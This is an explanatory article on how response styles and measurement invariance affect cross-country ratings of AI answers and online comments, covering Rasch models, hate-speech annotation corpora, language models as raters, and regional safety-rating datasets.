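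Annotation forms have few reversed questions. If annotators score an answer for helpfulness, correctness and clarity, a higher number is better on all three, so a country with generous annotators could pass an invariance test just as one with acquiescent annotators does. In a nested design, where each country's annotators rate a different set of answers, the extra generosity would raise the estimated quality of the answers rated in that country.

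### Extreme responding in simulated data

Liu, Harbaugh and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles on Testing Measurement Invariance*, tested how much extreme responding it takes to break invariance. They started from a 2007 survey in which American and Hong Kong students answered four questions about how good they were at mathematics, each with four options. About 20% of the American students chose only end points, and more than 10% of the Hong Kong students chose only the two middle options. (Some of them presumably meant it.)

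The researchers then simulated 3,000 students from each place, with strict invariance built in, and changed some of the answers. An affected American student who would have answered 1, 2, 4, 3 answered 1, 1, 4, 4. An affected Hong Kong student with the same opinions answered 2, 2, 3, 3. The researchers repeated the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of percentages. The table shows how often a chi-square difference test rejected each level of invariance.

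| Affected in Hong Kong | Affected in the US | Metric rejected | Scalar rejected | Strict rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% | 7% | 100% |
| 10% | 20% | 4% | 68% | 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 74% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 24% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

Strict invariance fails first, scalar invariance next and metric invariance last, roughly as the threshold argument predicts. A researcher who tested only the loadings would usually have found no violation. Samples of 3,000 make the chi-square test very sensitive, so a smaller study would miss more violations.

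The choice of test also matters. Because the chi-square test rejects invariance over even trivial differences in large samples, many researchers prefer the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is a perfect fit, and reject a level only if the index falls by 0.01 or more. With 10% of Hong Kong students and 20% of American students affected, the average CFI was 1.00 at every level, so anyone who relied on it would have accepted strict invariance.

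Liu and colleagues also found that response style distorted the comparison itself. The Hong Kong students' true average was 0.9 higher than the Americans', but in the same 10% and 20% condition, the scalar model estimated the gap at 1.31. Much of this error is a change of unit. The estimated variance among Americans rose from 1.6 to 3.74, because extreme answers look like strong and varied opinions. In pooled standard deviations, the gap rose only from 0.79 to 0.86. The exaggerated variance might therefore be the more serious problem for anyone who wants to know how divided a country is.

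### Is invariance necessary?

Most specialists think that measurement invariance is necessary for comparing groups. Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues, in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, hold that comparisons between groups are meaningful and unbiased only if the questionnaire is invariant. Christian Welzel, who studies values across countries, has argued against this for years. In a reply to a critic (*Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, 2016), he complained that researchers preoccupied with "internal coherence" reject measures that have strong "external linkages" with the things they ought to predict.

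The argument began with Welzel and Ronald Inglehart's measure of emancipative values, whose national averages were related to effective democracy. They built the index from parts that need not correlate in the same way everywhere. Van Vlimmeren and colleagues accept this for an index such as socio-economic status, which combines education, income and occupation however those three correlate. But they object that when several questions are meant to measure the same part, researchers need to know whether respondents understand them as being about the same thing.

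Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) added in *Non-invariance?* that invariance often fails for purely arithmetical reasons. When two countries' averages differ on a scale with fixed ends, the answers in one of them bunch up at one end of the scale. Suppose that opinions have a standard deviation of 1 in both countries, with an average of 0 in the first and 2 in the second, and that everyone has thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

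| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 3.00 | 4.62 |
| Standard deviation of answers | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| Rise in the answer per unit of opinion | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The ordinary factor model treats the rise in the last row as part of the loading, so the loadings differ and metric invariance fails, even though people in both countries understand the question and use the scale in the same way. The same thing could happen with ratings of a very good chatbot, which would mostly be 4s and 5s.

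In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reply that factor models for ordinal answers already deal with this. They are right about the example in the table, since a model with thresholds would find the same ones in both countries. They also think that Welzel and colleagues give too little reason to treat values as an index, and that checking a measure against external variables already assumes it is comparable between countries.

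That last objection matters especially for response style. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agree that mechanical use of invariance tests can mislead, but argue that a biased measure can still have all the expected correlations. For example, the 2009 comparison of national averages found more acquiescence in less democratic countries, so a questionnaire on traditional values with every item worded in the same direction could predict a lack of democracy even if it measured only people's readiness to agree.

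Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, defended their position with a mathematical proof that differing averages produce non-invariance on closed-ended scales. The proof is a good reason not to assume that people understood the questions differently whenever a test fails. It is much weaker evidence that external correlations can replace the test. Some annotation tasks allow a better external check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct, which doesn't depend on how anyone uses a rating scale.

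Scalar invariance requires two countries to differ consistently across all the statements, but a more radical objection is that an average can be meaningful even when the differences are uneven. Doctors can report the average effect of a drug that helps some patients more than others, and researchers could likewise report the average difference over a fixed set of statements. Dropping the statements that behave differently may change what the questionnaire measures. The objection seems reasonable for differential item functioning, where the effects on separate statements may partly cancel. It doesn't help with acquiescence, because a shift of 0.3 on every statement is still 0.3 after averaging.

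The choice of method may make little practical difference to some comparisons. In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt measured social and political trust using answers from 546,954 people in 39 countries. Simple national averages were practically indistinguishable from scores based on a factor model that allowed for small departures from invariance. This suggests that such departures on individual questions did little to distort the averages, but a response style that affected all the questions equally would have distorted both sets of scores.

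### Comparing many groups

With dozens of countries, exact invariance almost never holds, and partial invariance is awkward because researchers may end up comparing Chile with Peru on one set of statements and Chile with Spain on another. *Facing off with Scylla and Charybdis* (Van De Schoot, Kluytmans and colleagues, 2013) introduced approximate invariance as an alternative. This approach assumes that the difference between two countries' intercepts or loadings is close to zero, rather than exactly zero, and the researcher decides in advance how close.

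The alignment method instead assumes that most differences in intercepts and loadings between countries are tiny and a few are large. It first fits the factor model to each country separately, then searches for the national averages and spreads that leave as few sizeable differences as possible. Lomazzi (2018), in the journal *methods, data, analyses*, applied it to attitudes towards gender roles in 59 countries, too many to adjust by hand.

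Suppose annotators in two countries rate answers on five criteria, all with a loading of 1. The second country's intercepts are higher by 0.2 for accuracy, clarity, completeness and relevance, and by 1.0 for politeness. A plain average gives an overall difference of 0.36, which leaves gaps of 0.16 on each of the first four criteria and 0.64 on politeness. Alignment penalises each gap by roughly its square root, so the total penalty is 4√0.16 + √0.64 = 2.4 if the overall difference is 0.36, and √0.8 = 0.89 if it is 0.2. Alignment therefore estimates the overall difference as 0.2 and treats the remaining 0.8 on politeness as differential item functioning.

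Alignment is sensible if annotators in the second country have their own idea of politeness. If the leftover differences were spread evenly over all five criteria, there would be much less reason to prefer alignment to a plain average. Under either method, the 0.2 that all five criteria share could mean that these annotators think more highly of the answers or that they tend to give higher marks.

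## Detecting response style in annotation data

Survey researchers usually have to infer response styles from answers whose true values are unknown. An annotation team has an advantage because it chooses what people rate. It can give annotators in every country the same items, include some of known quality, and fit a series of statistical models to the results.

### Planting known items

The shared items should look like ordinary work, and most of them can be ordinary answers. A few should be pairs of equally good answers, such as two wordings of the same advice. (Exact copies are less useful, because annotators will spot them and call a tie.) When neither answer is better, the reward difference d in the earlier model of graded labels is 0, so only habits and chance affect the label. The groups from that model would respond like this:

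| Group | First answer better | About the same | Second answer better | "Much better" for either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 38% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Favours the first answer | 50% | 23% | 27% | 26% |
| Calls ties readily | 23% | 54% | 23% | 24% |
| Says "much better" readily | 38% | 24% | 38% | 54% |
| Less decisive | 38% | 24% | 38% | 24% |

Indecision doesn't show up in pairs of equally good answers, because it only weakens an annotator's response to a difference. Measuring it requires pairs with a known difference, such as a correct calculation and the same calculation with a mistake. Very easy pairs won't help much, since nearly everyone will get them right. A better approach is to make several versions of one answer, with one, two or three errors of varying subtlety.

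Pairs in which one answer contains an error partly solve the problem of distinguishing weak preferences from hesitant answers. If an error makes an answer worse by the same amount in every country, a group that chooses the correct answer less often must be less decisive, less careful or less knowledgeable. This assumption is reasonable for arithmetic errors but not for rude phrasing.

The team should also show some pairs again later with the answers in reverse order. An annotator who picks the first answer both times may have no preference between the two. But if a country's annotators pick the first answer both times much more often than they pick the second both times, they favour the first position.

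Ratings need a reverse-worded criterion. Suppose annotators say how far they agree that an answer is clear and, elsewhere on the form, that it is confusing. These are invented averages for three countries whose annotators rated the same answers:

| Country | "Clear" | "Confusing" | Average of the two | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| More acquiescent | 4.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
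| More favourable | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Acquiescence raises the average of the two, while a more favourable judgment raises the difference between them. The third country's annotators could still be either generous or sincerely impressed, and checking how they rate plainly bad answers should help to tell which.

### Style indices and the music study

A team can then calculate how often each annotator agrees, uses the end points of the scale or chooses the middle. As with surveys, this works best on varied content, so the team could ask new annotators a few questions on unrelated topics before they start. The earlier comparison of survey formats suggests that an index of extreme responding from those questions is more likely to carry over to ratings than an index of acquiescence.

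*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* shows that indices calculated from the ratings themselves are hard to interpret. Its 361 participants, 140 in Japan, 117 in Italy and 104 in Argentina, listened to short clips AI-generated from the prompts "sweet", "sour", "bitter" and "salty". They rated the clips from 1 to 5 on 12 descriptors covering tastes, emotions, heat and cold.

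| Measure | Japan | Argentina | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (acquiescence index) | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Share of 1s and 5s (extreme-responding index) | 26% | 48% | 47% |
| Standard deviation of one person's ratings | 1.17 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two rows suggest that the Japanese participants agreed more readily and avoided the end points. But their ratings were also the most spread out, which is odd for people who avoid extremes. The low averages in Argentina and Italy explain this. With an average of about 2, at least three-quarters of the end-point answers in those countries must have been 1s. A 1 may be a sensible answer when rating how salty a tune sounds. A person who gives many 1s will score low on acquiescence and high on extreme responding, so the two indices partly measure the same thing.

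The researchers then standardised the ratings by subtracting each participant's mean and dividing by that participant's standard deviation. Country accounted for 6.9% of the variation not explained by the other terms in the model in the original ratings, but less than 0.1% in the standardised ratings. The researchers concluded that much of the apparent difference between countries came from how participants used the rating scale.

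That conclusion is too strong. Standardising gives every participant an average of zero, so it would have removed the overall difference between countries even if Japanese listeners really did hear more taste and emotion in the clips.

The differences that remained after standardising are more informative, because standardising does not automatically remove or preserve them. Countries still differed in which descriptors they rated highly (2.6% of the variation before standardising and 2.8% after) and in which descriptors they matched with which prompts (1.6% and 1.8%). For example, the table shows how closely the roughness of a clip's sound correlated with ratings of two tastes.

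| Country | Roughness and sour | Roughness and bitter |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Argentina | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Japan | 0.30 | 0.29 |

A general habit of agreeing or choosing the ends of the scale would affect sour and bitter ratings alike, so it can't explain why Italians called rough clips sour and Argentines called them bitter. Translation might explain it, since participants answered in their own languages. The samples also differed in musical experience and age. Two-thirds of the Japanese participants had no musical experience, compared with about a third of the others. The average age was 27 among the Japanese participants and 42 among the Argentines. The main model adjusted for musical experience and gender but not for age.

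### Fitting the models in order

Indices ignore the fact that everyone rated the same answers. An ordinal model can make use of it. For an annotator in group g and an answer i, write

P(rating is k or higher) = σ(s_g·θ_i + c_g + u_gi − f_g·τ_k).

Here θ_i is the quality of the answer and τ_k is a threshold, and both are the same for every group. The other terms describe how a group differs from a reference group, for which s and f are 1 and c and u are 0. The team fits the model four times, allowing more differences each time:

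1. Common thresholds: every group has the reference group's values.
2. Group shift: c can vary, so a group can rate everything higher or lower.
3. Group spread: f and s can vary too. A small f brings the thresholds closer together, and a large s makes ratings follow quality more closely.
4. Item-by-group terms: u can vary, so a group can rate particular answers higher or lower than the rest of its ratings would predict.

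In the last step, most of the u terms have to be zero or close to it. Otherwise the model couldn't distinguish a group that likes every answer more from one that rates everything generously.

The next table shows how each difference changes the average ratings of three answers, with thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3. The last column shows the share of the middling answer's ratings that are 1s or 5s.

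| Group | Poor (θ = −2) | Middling (θ = 0) | Good (θ = 2) | 1s and 5s for the middling answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.05 | 3.00 | 3.95 | 9% |
| Shift (c = 1) | 2.52 | 3.48 | 4.36 | 14% |
| Closer thresholds (f = 0.5) | 1.67 | 3.00 | 4.33 | 36% |
| Follows quality more closely (s = 1.5) | 1.64 | 3.00 | 4.36 | 9% |
| Likes the middling answer more (u = 1) | 2.05 | 3.48 | 3.95 | 14% |

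If allowing a shift for each group improves the model's fit, annotators in some countries give higher ratings overall. They may be generous, acquiescent or pleased with the answers, and the planted items are needed to tell which.

If allowing a different spread improves the fit, the averages alone are not enough to determine why. A group whose thresholds are closer together and a group whose ratings follow quality more closely have almost identical averages, but only the first gives many 1s and 5s to a middling answer. Shared sets should therefore include plenty of middling answers.

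Even s and f can't fully separate strong feelings from closely spaced thresholds, because both also depend on how much people's judgments waver. Graded labels leave a similar ambiguity.

Item-by-group terms correspond to differential item functioning. If they improve the fit, the team should read the answers concerned. Annotators in one country may know that the advice about tenancy law is wrong there, or the translation may be bad. A general response style is unlikely to explain the improvement. None of the four models describes midpoint responding well, so a model in which every threshold can differ by group is also worth trying.

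With enough data, even a trivial improvement will be statistically significant, so the team should check whether the larger model also predicts ratings that weren't used to fit it. The model should also include a shift for each annotator. Otherwise, the harsh ratings of three people could be mistaken for a-country-wide tendency.

For the same reason, the number of annotators matters more than the number of ratings. In the earlier study of fictional characters, differences between samples accounted for 8.2% of the variation in extreme responding, which puts a typical sample about 0.3 standard deviations from the average. A team would need about 175 annotators in each of two countries to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size between them, even if it could measure each person's style perfectly.

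### The many-facet Rasch model

Amidei, Piwek and Willis, in *Identifying Annotator Bias*, proposed using models of this general kind to compare annotators and find unusual ones. The largest example in AI annotation is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the dataset mentioned earlier with 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, describe how they built it. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence, and the researchers combined the answers with the many-facet Rasch model:

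log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k.

The left side compares two neighbouring options on the form. It is the log-odds that rater j gives comment n option k on question i, rather than the option just below. The terms on the right are:

- θ_n, the hatefulness of the comment.
- δ_i, the difficulty of the question. A comment has to be far more hateful before people agree that it calls for genocide than before they agree that it is insulting.
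- α_j, the severity of the rater.
- τ_k, the extra difficulty of the step from option k−1 to option k, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree".

Kennedy and colleagues put one comment, which abuses an immigrant for not speaking the language, at θ = 1.18. The insult question has a difficulty of −0.94. Suppose it has four options and, to invent some numbers, steps at −1.5, 0 and 1.5. For a rater with a severity of 0, the log-odds of the last step are 1.18 + 0.94 − 0 − 1.5 = 0.62, so "strongly agree" is e^0.62, or about 1.9, times as likely as "agree". Working through all the steps gives these probabilities:

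| Rater's severity | Disagree | Neither | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4% | 34% | 62% |
| 1 | 1% | 16% | 49% | 34% |

The genocide question has a difficulty of 3.11. If its only answers were yes and no, with a step of 0, the same two raters would answer yes for this comment 13% and 5% of the time. For any comment or question, raising a rater's severity by 1 divides the odds of choosing an answer over the one just below it by about 2.7.

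To separate severe raters from mild comments, the researchers needed to link all the annotators through shared comments. Each annotator received 26 comments, including six from a small reference set that many others also rated. The other 20 came in groups of four, and each group went to four different annotators. At $7 per annotator, labelling cost about $78,000 before any fees. The severity estimates had a reliability of 0.94, so nearly all the variation in them reflected lasting differences between raters in the study rather than noise. All the raters were in the United States, so the corpus can't show how severity varies between countries. A multinational team could copy the design and compare average severity by country, which would correspond to the group shift c.

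Detecting acquiescence would require changing the form. Five of its questions ask whether annotators agree with a statement, and all five statements are negative claims about the comment. An annotator who agrees too readily therefore looks like one with low severity. The other questions use different formats, so a useful check would be whether low severity appears only on the five statements.

Kennedy and colleagues also reject models with a separate slope for each question, because the order of difficulty can then depend on the comment. Similarly, if raters had their own slopes, one rater could be harsher than another on good answers and kinder on bad ones. Avoiding such reversals is a good reason to prefer the Rasch model for building a scale, but extreme responders do differ from other raters in this way.

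In a Rasch analysis, such raters fit the model poorly. In *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) calculated an infit statistic for each annotator, which is 1 if the ratings vary as much as the model expects. They removed annotators whose infit was outside the range from 0.37 to 1.9, along with people who finished too quickly or failed other checks. This left 8,472 annotators and 39,565 comments.

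The group with closer thresholds in the earlier table would have an infit of about 1.9 on those three answers, right at the upper limit. A filter intended for careless annotators could therefore remove many careful ones from a country where people favour the end points of the scale. A multinational team should count exclusions by country before deleting any data.

### Annotators who belong to the target group

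In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) used the same corpus to test whether people rate comments about their own racial group differently. Their three methods would also work for countries and topics.

Fitting the Rasch model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, with the difficulty of the questions held fixed, gave two severities for each of 4,276 annotators. For the median Black annotator, the odds of choosing a higher option were 1.42 times as great for comments about Black people as for comments about white people. For the median white annotator, they were 0.97 times as great. General severity can't explain this difference, because the method compares each annotator with themselves.

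Next, they added a term for each combination of annotator and target group to a single model. The results correlated at 0.77 with those of the first method, but most individual terms were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This is unsurprising, since these annotators had rated an average of only about six relevant comments each.

The final model replaced the individual terms with one for each combination of the annotator's racial group and the comment's target, giving 64 terms for eight groups. This clearly improved the fit. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators were all significantly more likely to see hateful features in comments about their own group. The group-level version is the most practical for annotation teams because it needs few ratings from each person.

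Comparing agreement within each group would not have revealed the pattern, because Black annotators agreed with one another about as much as white annotators did. Two groups can be equally consistent while using different standards. Sachdeva and colleagues also decline to call the difference a bias, because there is no correct answer to measure it against and the people a comment targets may understand it better. The same caution applies if, for example, Indian annotators are stricter about answers on India.

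### Language models as raters

*Rating the Raters* applied the Rasch model to nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, that answered the same ten questions. On the scale calibrated with human ratings, all nine had lower severity than the median person, so they more readily rated hateful features as present. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation of 0.52).

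The models' severity differed greatly between questions, which a single number could not show. When the researchers added a term for each combination of model and question, 30 of the 90 terms were significant, compared with about nine expected by chance even at the loosest significance level they marked. The models were more likely than their overall severity would predict to label a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to label it as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. For the comment about the immigrant, 65% of people and 22% of the models labelled it dehumanising.

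Four of the nine models also became significantly more severe when the genocide question came first and the mildest question came last. For GPT-OSS 120B, this order reduced the odds of choosing a higher option by almost half. These four were the least capable of the nine, so stronger models may be less affected. Human annotators could also react to question order, and randomising it on the shared items would be a simple way to check.

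The models could agree well on the violence question, even though its thresholds were out of order, because a Rasch threshold compares only two neighbouring options. Suppose a question has three options, and the step from "disagree" to "neither" is at 1 while the step from "neither" to "agree" is at −1. A comment that is hateful enough to move a rater off "disagree" is then more than hateful enough to reach "agree". The probabilities for three comments would be:

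| Comment's position | Disagree | Neither | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 94% | 5% | 2% |
| 0 | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| 2 | 2% | 5% | 94% |

"Neither" is never the most likely answer, so raters are in effect using the form as a yes-or-no question, even though two raters would give the same answer to the first or last comment about 88% of the time. A reward model trained on their ratings would treat "neither" as a meaningful halfway point, although raters hardly ever use it that way.

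Merging response options is a sensible fix for out-of-order thresholds when the question is close to yes-or-no, such as whether a comment calls for violence or whether an answer is factually correct. But if the thresholds are in order for one country's annotators and out of order for another's, merging the options would hide a difference in response style, so the team should check each country separately first.

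### What public preference datasets allow

To run all of these tests, a team needs each annotator's identifier and country, items shared between countries, and the order in which the answers appeared. Zhang and colleagues compare several public datasets in their description of the Community Alignment dataset, which they released with their five-country survey. The table adds HelpSteer3, described above.

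| Dataset | Type of label | Separate records for each annotator | Annotators per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Pairwise | No | 1 |
| PRISM | Rating, 1 to 100 | Yes | 1 |
| HelpSteer3 | Graded pairwise | No | Up to 3 individual labels |
| Community Alignment | Favourite of four answers | Yes | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

PRISM has ratings and identifies its participants, but they held their own conversations, so people in one country may have given higher ratings because they asked easier questions. Community Alignment is better suited to comparing countries, with a median of 67 comparisons per annotator, but a researcher would first have to check how many of its shared prompts, with the same answers, went to annotators in more than one country. Like the survey, the dataset records only people's favourites, so it can't show how they use a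 scale. In DICES, which Zhang and colleagues also mention, several people rated each conversation, but only for safety.

Choices are enough to look for differential item functioning in pairs. The researcher converts the share of annotators who chose answer A into log-odds for each country, then compares the countries across many pairs. Here is an invented example, with the log-odds in brackets:

| Pair | First country chose A | Second country chose A |
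|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% (0.5) | 56% (0.25) |
| 2 | 73% (1.0) | 62% (0.5) |
| 3 | 88% (2.0) | 73% (1.0) |
| 4 | 73% (1.0) | 38% (−0.5) |

On the first three pairs, the second country's log-odds are half the first country's. Its annotators may be less decisive, or they may care less about the differences. On the fourth pair, the same halving would predict that 62% chose A, but only 38% did. Indecision can move a share toward 50% but not past it, so something about that pair must differ between the countries. If the answers appeared in random order and there were enough annotators to rule out chance, the likely causes are a difference in taste or local knowledge, or a bad translation.

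## Regional differences in AI ratings: values or scale use

Several studies have found that people from different parts of the world rate AI answers and online comments differently. The researchers usually attribute this to differences in values. They may well be right, but groups with the same values can also give different ratings if they use the scale differently.

A response style affects ratings of every subject in much the same way, while values should matter more for some subjects than for others. People in a religious country might object strongly to a joke about a saint and hardly at all to a joke about a football team, whereas severe raters would object more than other people to both. A similar difference in ratings across all subjects is therefore weak evidence of different values, and a difference that depends on the subject is much better evidence.

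### The same answer, 35 points apart

PRISM participants held three kinds of conversation with chatbots: on any subject, about values, and about something controversial. They wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely received the same answer. Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases where they did, and people's scores for the same answer differed by 35 points on average, compared with about 33 points for two sliders set at random between 1 and 100.

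This large spread in ratings could partly reflect how people use the scale, because two people who both think an answer is decent could easily give it 60 and 95. Some of the spread must also come from inconsistency, since the repeated ratings described earlier show that one person can give the same greeting 10 and then 100. The 40 shared answers are also far too few to compare countries.

PRISM's own data could help to separate opinion from scale use, because participants saw up to four answers at once. If one person gave an answer 60, another gave it 95, and both preferred it to everything else on the screen, they probably differ mainly in how they use the slider. If one ranked it first and the other last, they more likely disagree about the answer. (The other answers on the screen would often differ too, so this would work better for a large group than for any one pair of people.)

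### Offensive comments in 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found online comments. Their dataset, D3CODE, contains 153,251 ratings of more than 4,500 comments on a five-point scale starting at 0 (not offensive at all). About 30 people rated each comment, in a crossed design.

Participants also completed a questionnaire on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Davani and colleagues found large regional differences in what people considered offensive, partly explained by concern for care and purity. They concluded that moral values shape these judgments.

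A response style could produce some of this link, because the moral questionnaire also uses a rating scale. Someone who tends to pick high numbers will seem both deeply moral and easily offended. But a response style should make all six concerns predict offence, whereas care and purity stood out. This favours values as the explanation, though not decisively. When six scores rise and fall together, a statistical model may attribute most of their shared effect to whichever one or two best capture what they have in common.

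Two checks could make the case for values much stronger. Researchers could subtract each person's average score across the six concerns from their purity score, then see whether people who care more about purity than about the other concerns still take more offence. They could also see whether the link between purity and offence is strongest for comments about religion or sex. A habit of choosing high numbers wouldn't lead to either result.

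### Cultural zones in eight datasets

The broadest evidence comes from Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that reported both where raters came from and their age, gender or ethnicity, and found only eight. They assigned each rater's country to a cultural zone from the Inglehart–Welzel map, such as "Latin America" or "Protestant Europe". The map uses the World Values Survey to place countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to self-expression.

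Zones improved the prediction of safety ratings in six of the eight datasets, even after the model accounted for demographics. The table's last column shows how much of the remaining difference between raters the zones explained.

| Dataset | What people rated | Did zones rate the same items? | Zones improve prediction? | Rater differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | Offensive comments | Yes | Yes | 4.8% |
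| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | Yes | Yes | 6.5% |
| CREHate | Hate speech | Yes | Yes | 1.1% |
| Severity | Harmful topics | Yes | Yes | 3.2% |
| CulturalFrames | AI images | No | Yes | 18.5% |
| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | No | Yes | 1.1% |
| DIVE | AI images | Yes, but not balanced by zone | No | None |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | Yes, but 97% of raters from one zone | No | 2.1% (not significant) |

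All four datasets with a crossed design show an effect. The effect is largest in CulturalFrames, but raters from each culture judged a different set of images there, so part of the difference may come from the images.

Saakyan and colleagues conclude that cultural values affect judgments of safety. But their model can't separate values from severity. Leaving out demographics, it predicts rater i's rating of item j as

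H_ij = β₀ + β_zone + u_i + v_j + ε_ij.

Here v_j is how harmful item j seems to raters in general, u_i is how much higher or lower rater i's ratings are than other people's, and ε_ij is the residual. The zone effect β_zone, which is the group shift in the previous section's sequence of models, adds the same amount to every rating from that zone. Raters in a zone could produce this pattern either by scoring more severely or by being more easily offended by everything. The model lacks the item-by-group terms that could show whether raters in a zone object more to some items than to others.

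Age and gender differences complicate the idea that each zone's ratings shift by a single amount. In D3CODE, women in English-speaking countries rated comments 0.26 points more offensive than men did, while women in the Confucian zone, which includes Japan and China, rated them 0.28 points less offensive than men did. A rating habit shared by everyone in a zone can't explain why the gender gap reverses between zones. Different habits among men and women might, but that explanation starts to seem strained.

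### Two scales that run in opposite directions

Comparing D3CODE with PRISM gives a rough test of response style. Raters gave higher numbers to more offensive comments in D3CODE and to safer conversations in PRISM. Saakyan and colleagues subtracted PRISM's safety scores from 100 so that higher scores always mean more harmful. The table shows how each zone's average differed from that of English-speaking countries.

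| Zone | D3CODE, 0 to 4 | PRISM, 100 minus safety |
|---|---|---|
| African-Islamic | +0.30 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Latin America | +0.29 | +4.6 |
| Protestant Europe | +0.16 | +4.7 |
| West and South Asia | +0.15 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Confucian | −0.19 | +7.2 |

Severe raters should have higher figures in both columns, as raters from Latin America and Protestant Europe do. Raters who avoid the end points should also have higher figures in both, because most ratings in both datasets lie towards the harmless end and moving them to the middle makes the raters look harsher. Raters who prefer high numbers should report more offence in D3CODE and more safety in PRISM, and those who prefer low numbers should do the reverse.

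Raters from the Confucian zone fit the last description. They gave low ratings for both offensiveness and safety. Stricter values would explain the low safety ratings but not the low offensiveness ratings. A general reluctance to choose high numbers would explain both, and would also fit the low acquiescence that surveys have found in Japan.

This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. PRISM participants rated their own conversations, and those from the Confucian zone may have had less safe ones. The 95% confidence interval for their PRISM figure runs from 1.7 to 12.7, and the two datasets have different mixes of countries. A team could easily repeat the comparison properly by asking the same people to rate both how safe and how harmful the same answers are.

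Countries' scores on the two value axes don't settle the question either. In D3CODE, people in more secular countries found comments less offensive, as expected if values explain the differences. In PRISM, the zones were predictive but the value scores were not. Even a strong relationship with value scores would be ambiguous, because acquiescence is also higher in collectivist and poorer countries. The value scores also come from a survey, so response styles may affect them.

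### Items that only one group calls unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues also estimate how many unsafe items a developer would miss by leaving out part of the world. They divide the map into four quadrants:

| Quadrant | Values |
|---|---|
| I | Secular, self-expression |
| II | Secular, survival |
| III | Traditional, survival |
| IV | Traditional, self-expression |

An item is "culturally sensitive" if one quadrant would probably call it unsafe and the others would probably call it safe. About 10% of items met this definition in most of the datasets.

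The calculation starts by reducing each rating to safe or unsafe. For most rating scales, anything above 0 counts as unsafe, because the researchers wanted to miss as little harm as possible. Only the threshold between ratings of 0 and 1 then matters. Suppose two groups find a comment equally offensive, and perceptions of its offensiveness in each group follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the threshold is −0.3 for the first group and 0.3 for the second, 62% of the first group and 38% of the second will rate the comment above 0. The comment then counts as unsafe for the first group and safe for the second.

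The Severity dataset shows how much the cut-off for an unsafe rating matters. Its scale runs from "not at all upsetting" to "extremely upsetting", and treating every rating above 0 as unsafe made every item unsafe. The researchers therefore raised the cut-off to 3, "very upsetting", for that dataset alone. They tested how sensitive their results were to other settings, but not to the cut-off in datasets such as D3CODE.

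The next step turns votes into a probability. If k of n raters in a quadrant call an item unsafe, the quadrant's true unsafe rate θ has the distribution Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and H is the probability that θ is above one half. The score for quadrant q is

S_q = H_q × (1 − H_r) × (1 − H_s) × …,

where r, s and so on are the other quadrants with enough raters. An item is sensitive if exactly one quadrant's score is above 0.5. Suppose that only two quadrants have enough raters, with eight people each, and that five in the first and three in the second call a comment unsafe. H is then 0.75 for the first quadrant and 0.25 for the second, which gives the first a score of 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56. So a vote of five against three is enough to make a comment culturally sensitive.

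Chance alone often produces such a split. Suppose two quadrants agree perfectly about every comment and have the same thresholds. If the comments' true unsafe rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and eight people from each quadrant vote on each comment, about 9% of comments will still count as culturally sensitive. D3CODE averages about 30 raters per comment across four quadrants, and its rate is 10.9%. The real data are more complicated than this example, but much of the 10% could plausibly be due to chance. With a stricter cut-off of 0.7 for the score, the average rate over the datasets falls to about 3%.

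In DICES-990, Indian and American raters judged the same conversations, with about 50 raters for each. Of the 130 sensitive conversations, 107 were rated unsafe only by the Indian raters and 23 only by the Americans. Luck would produce similar numbers in each direction, so it can't explain the whole difference. A general difference in severity would produce a lopsided result like this one, and Indian raters did have 2.9 times the odds of calling a conversation unsafe. But greater severity among Indian raters would make cases like the 23 that only the Americans rated unsafe less likely. Some of those are probably luck, and the rest would be a good place to look for real differences in values.

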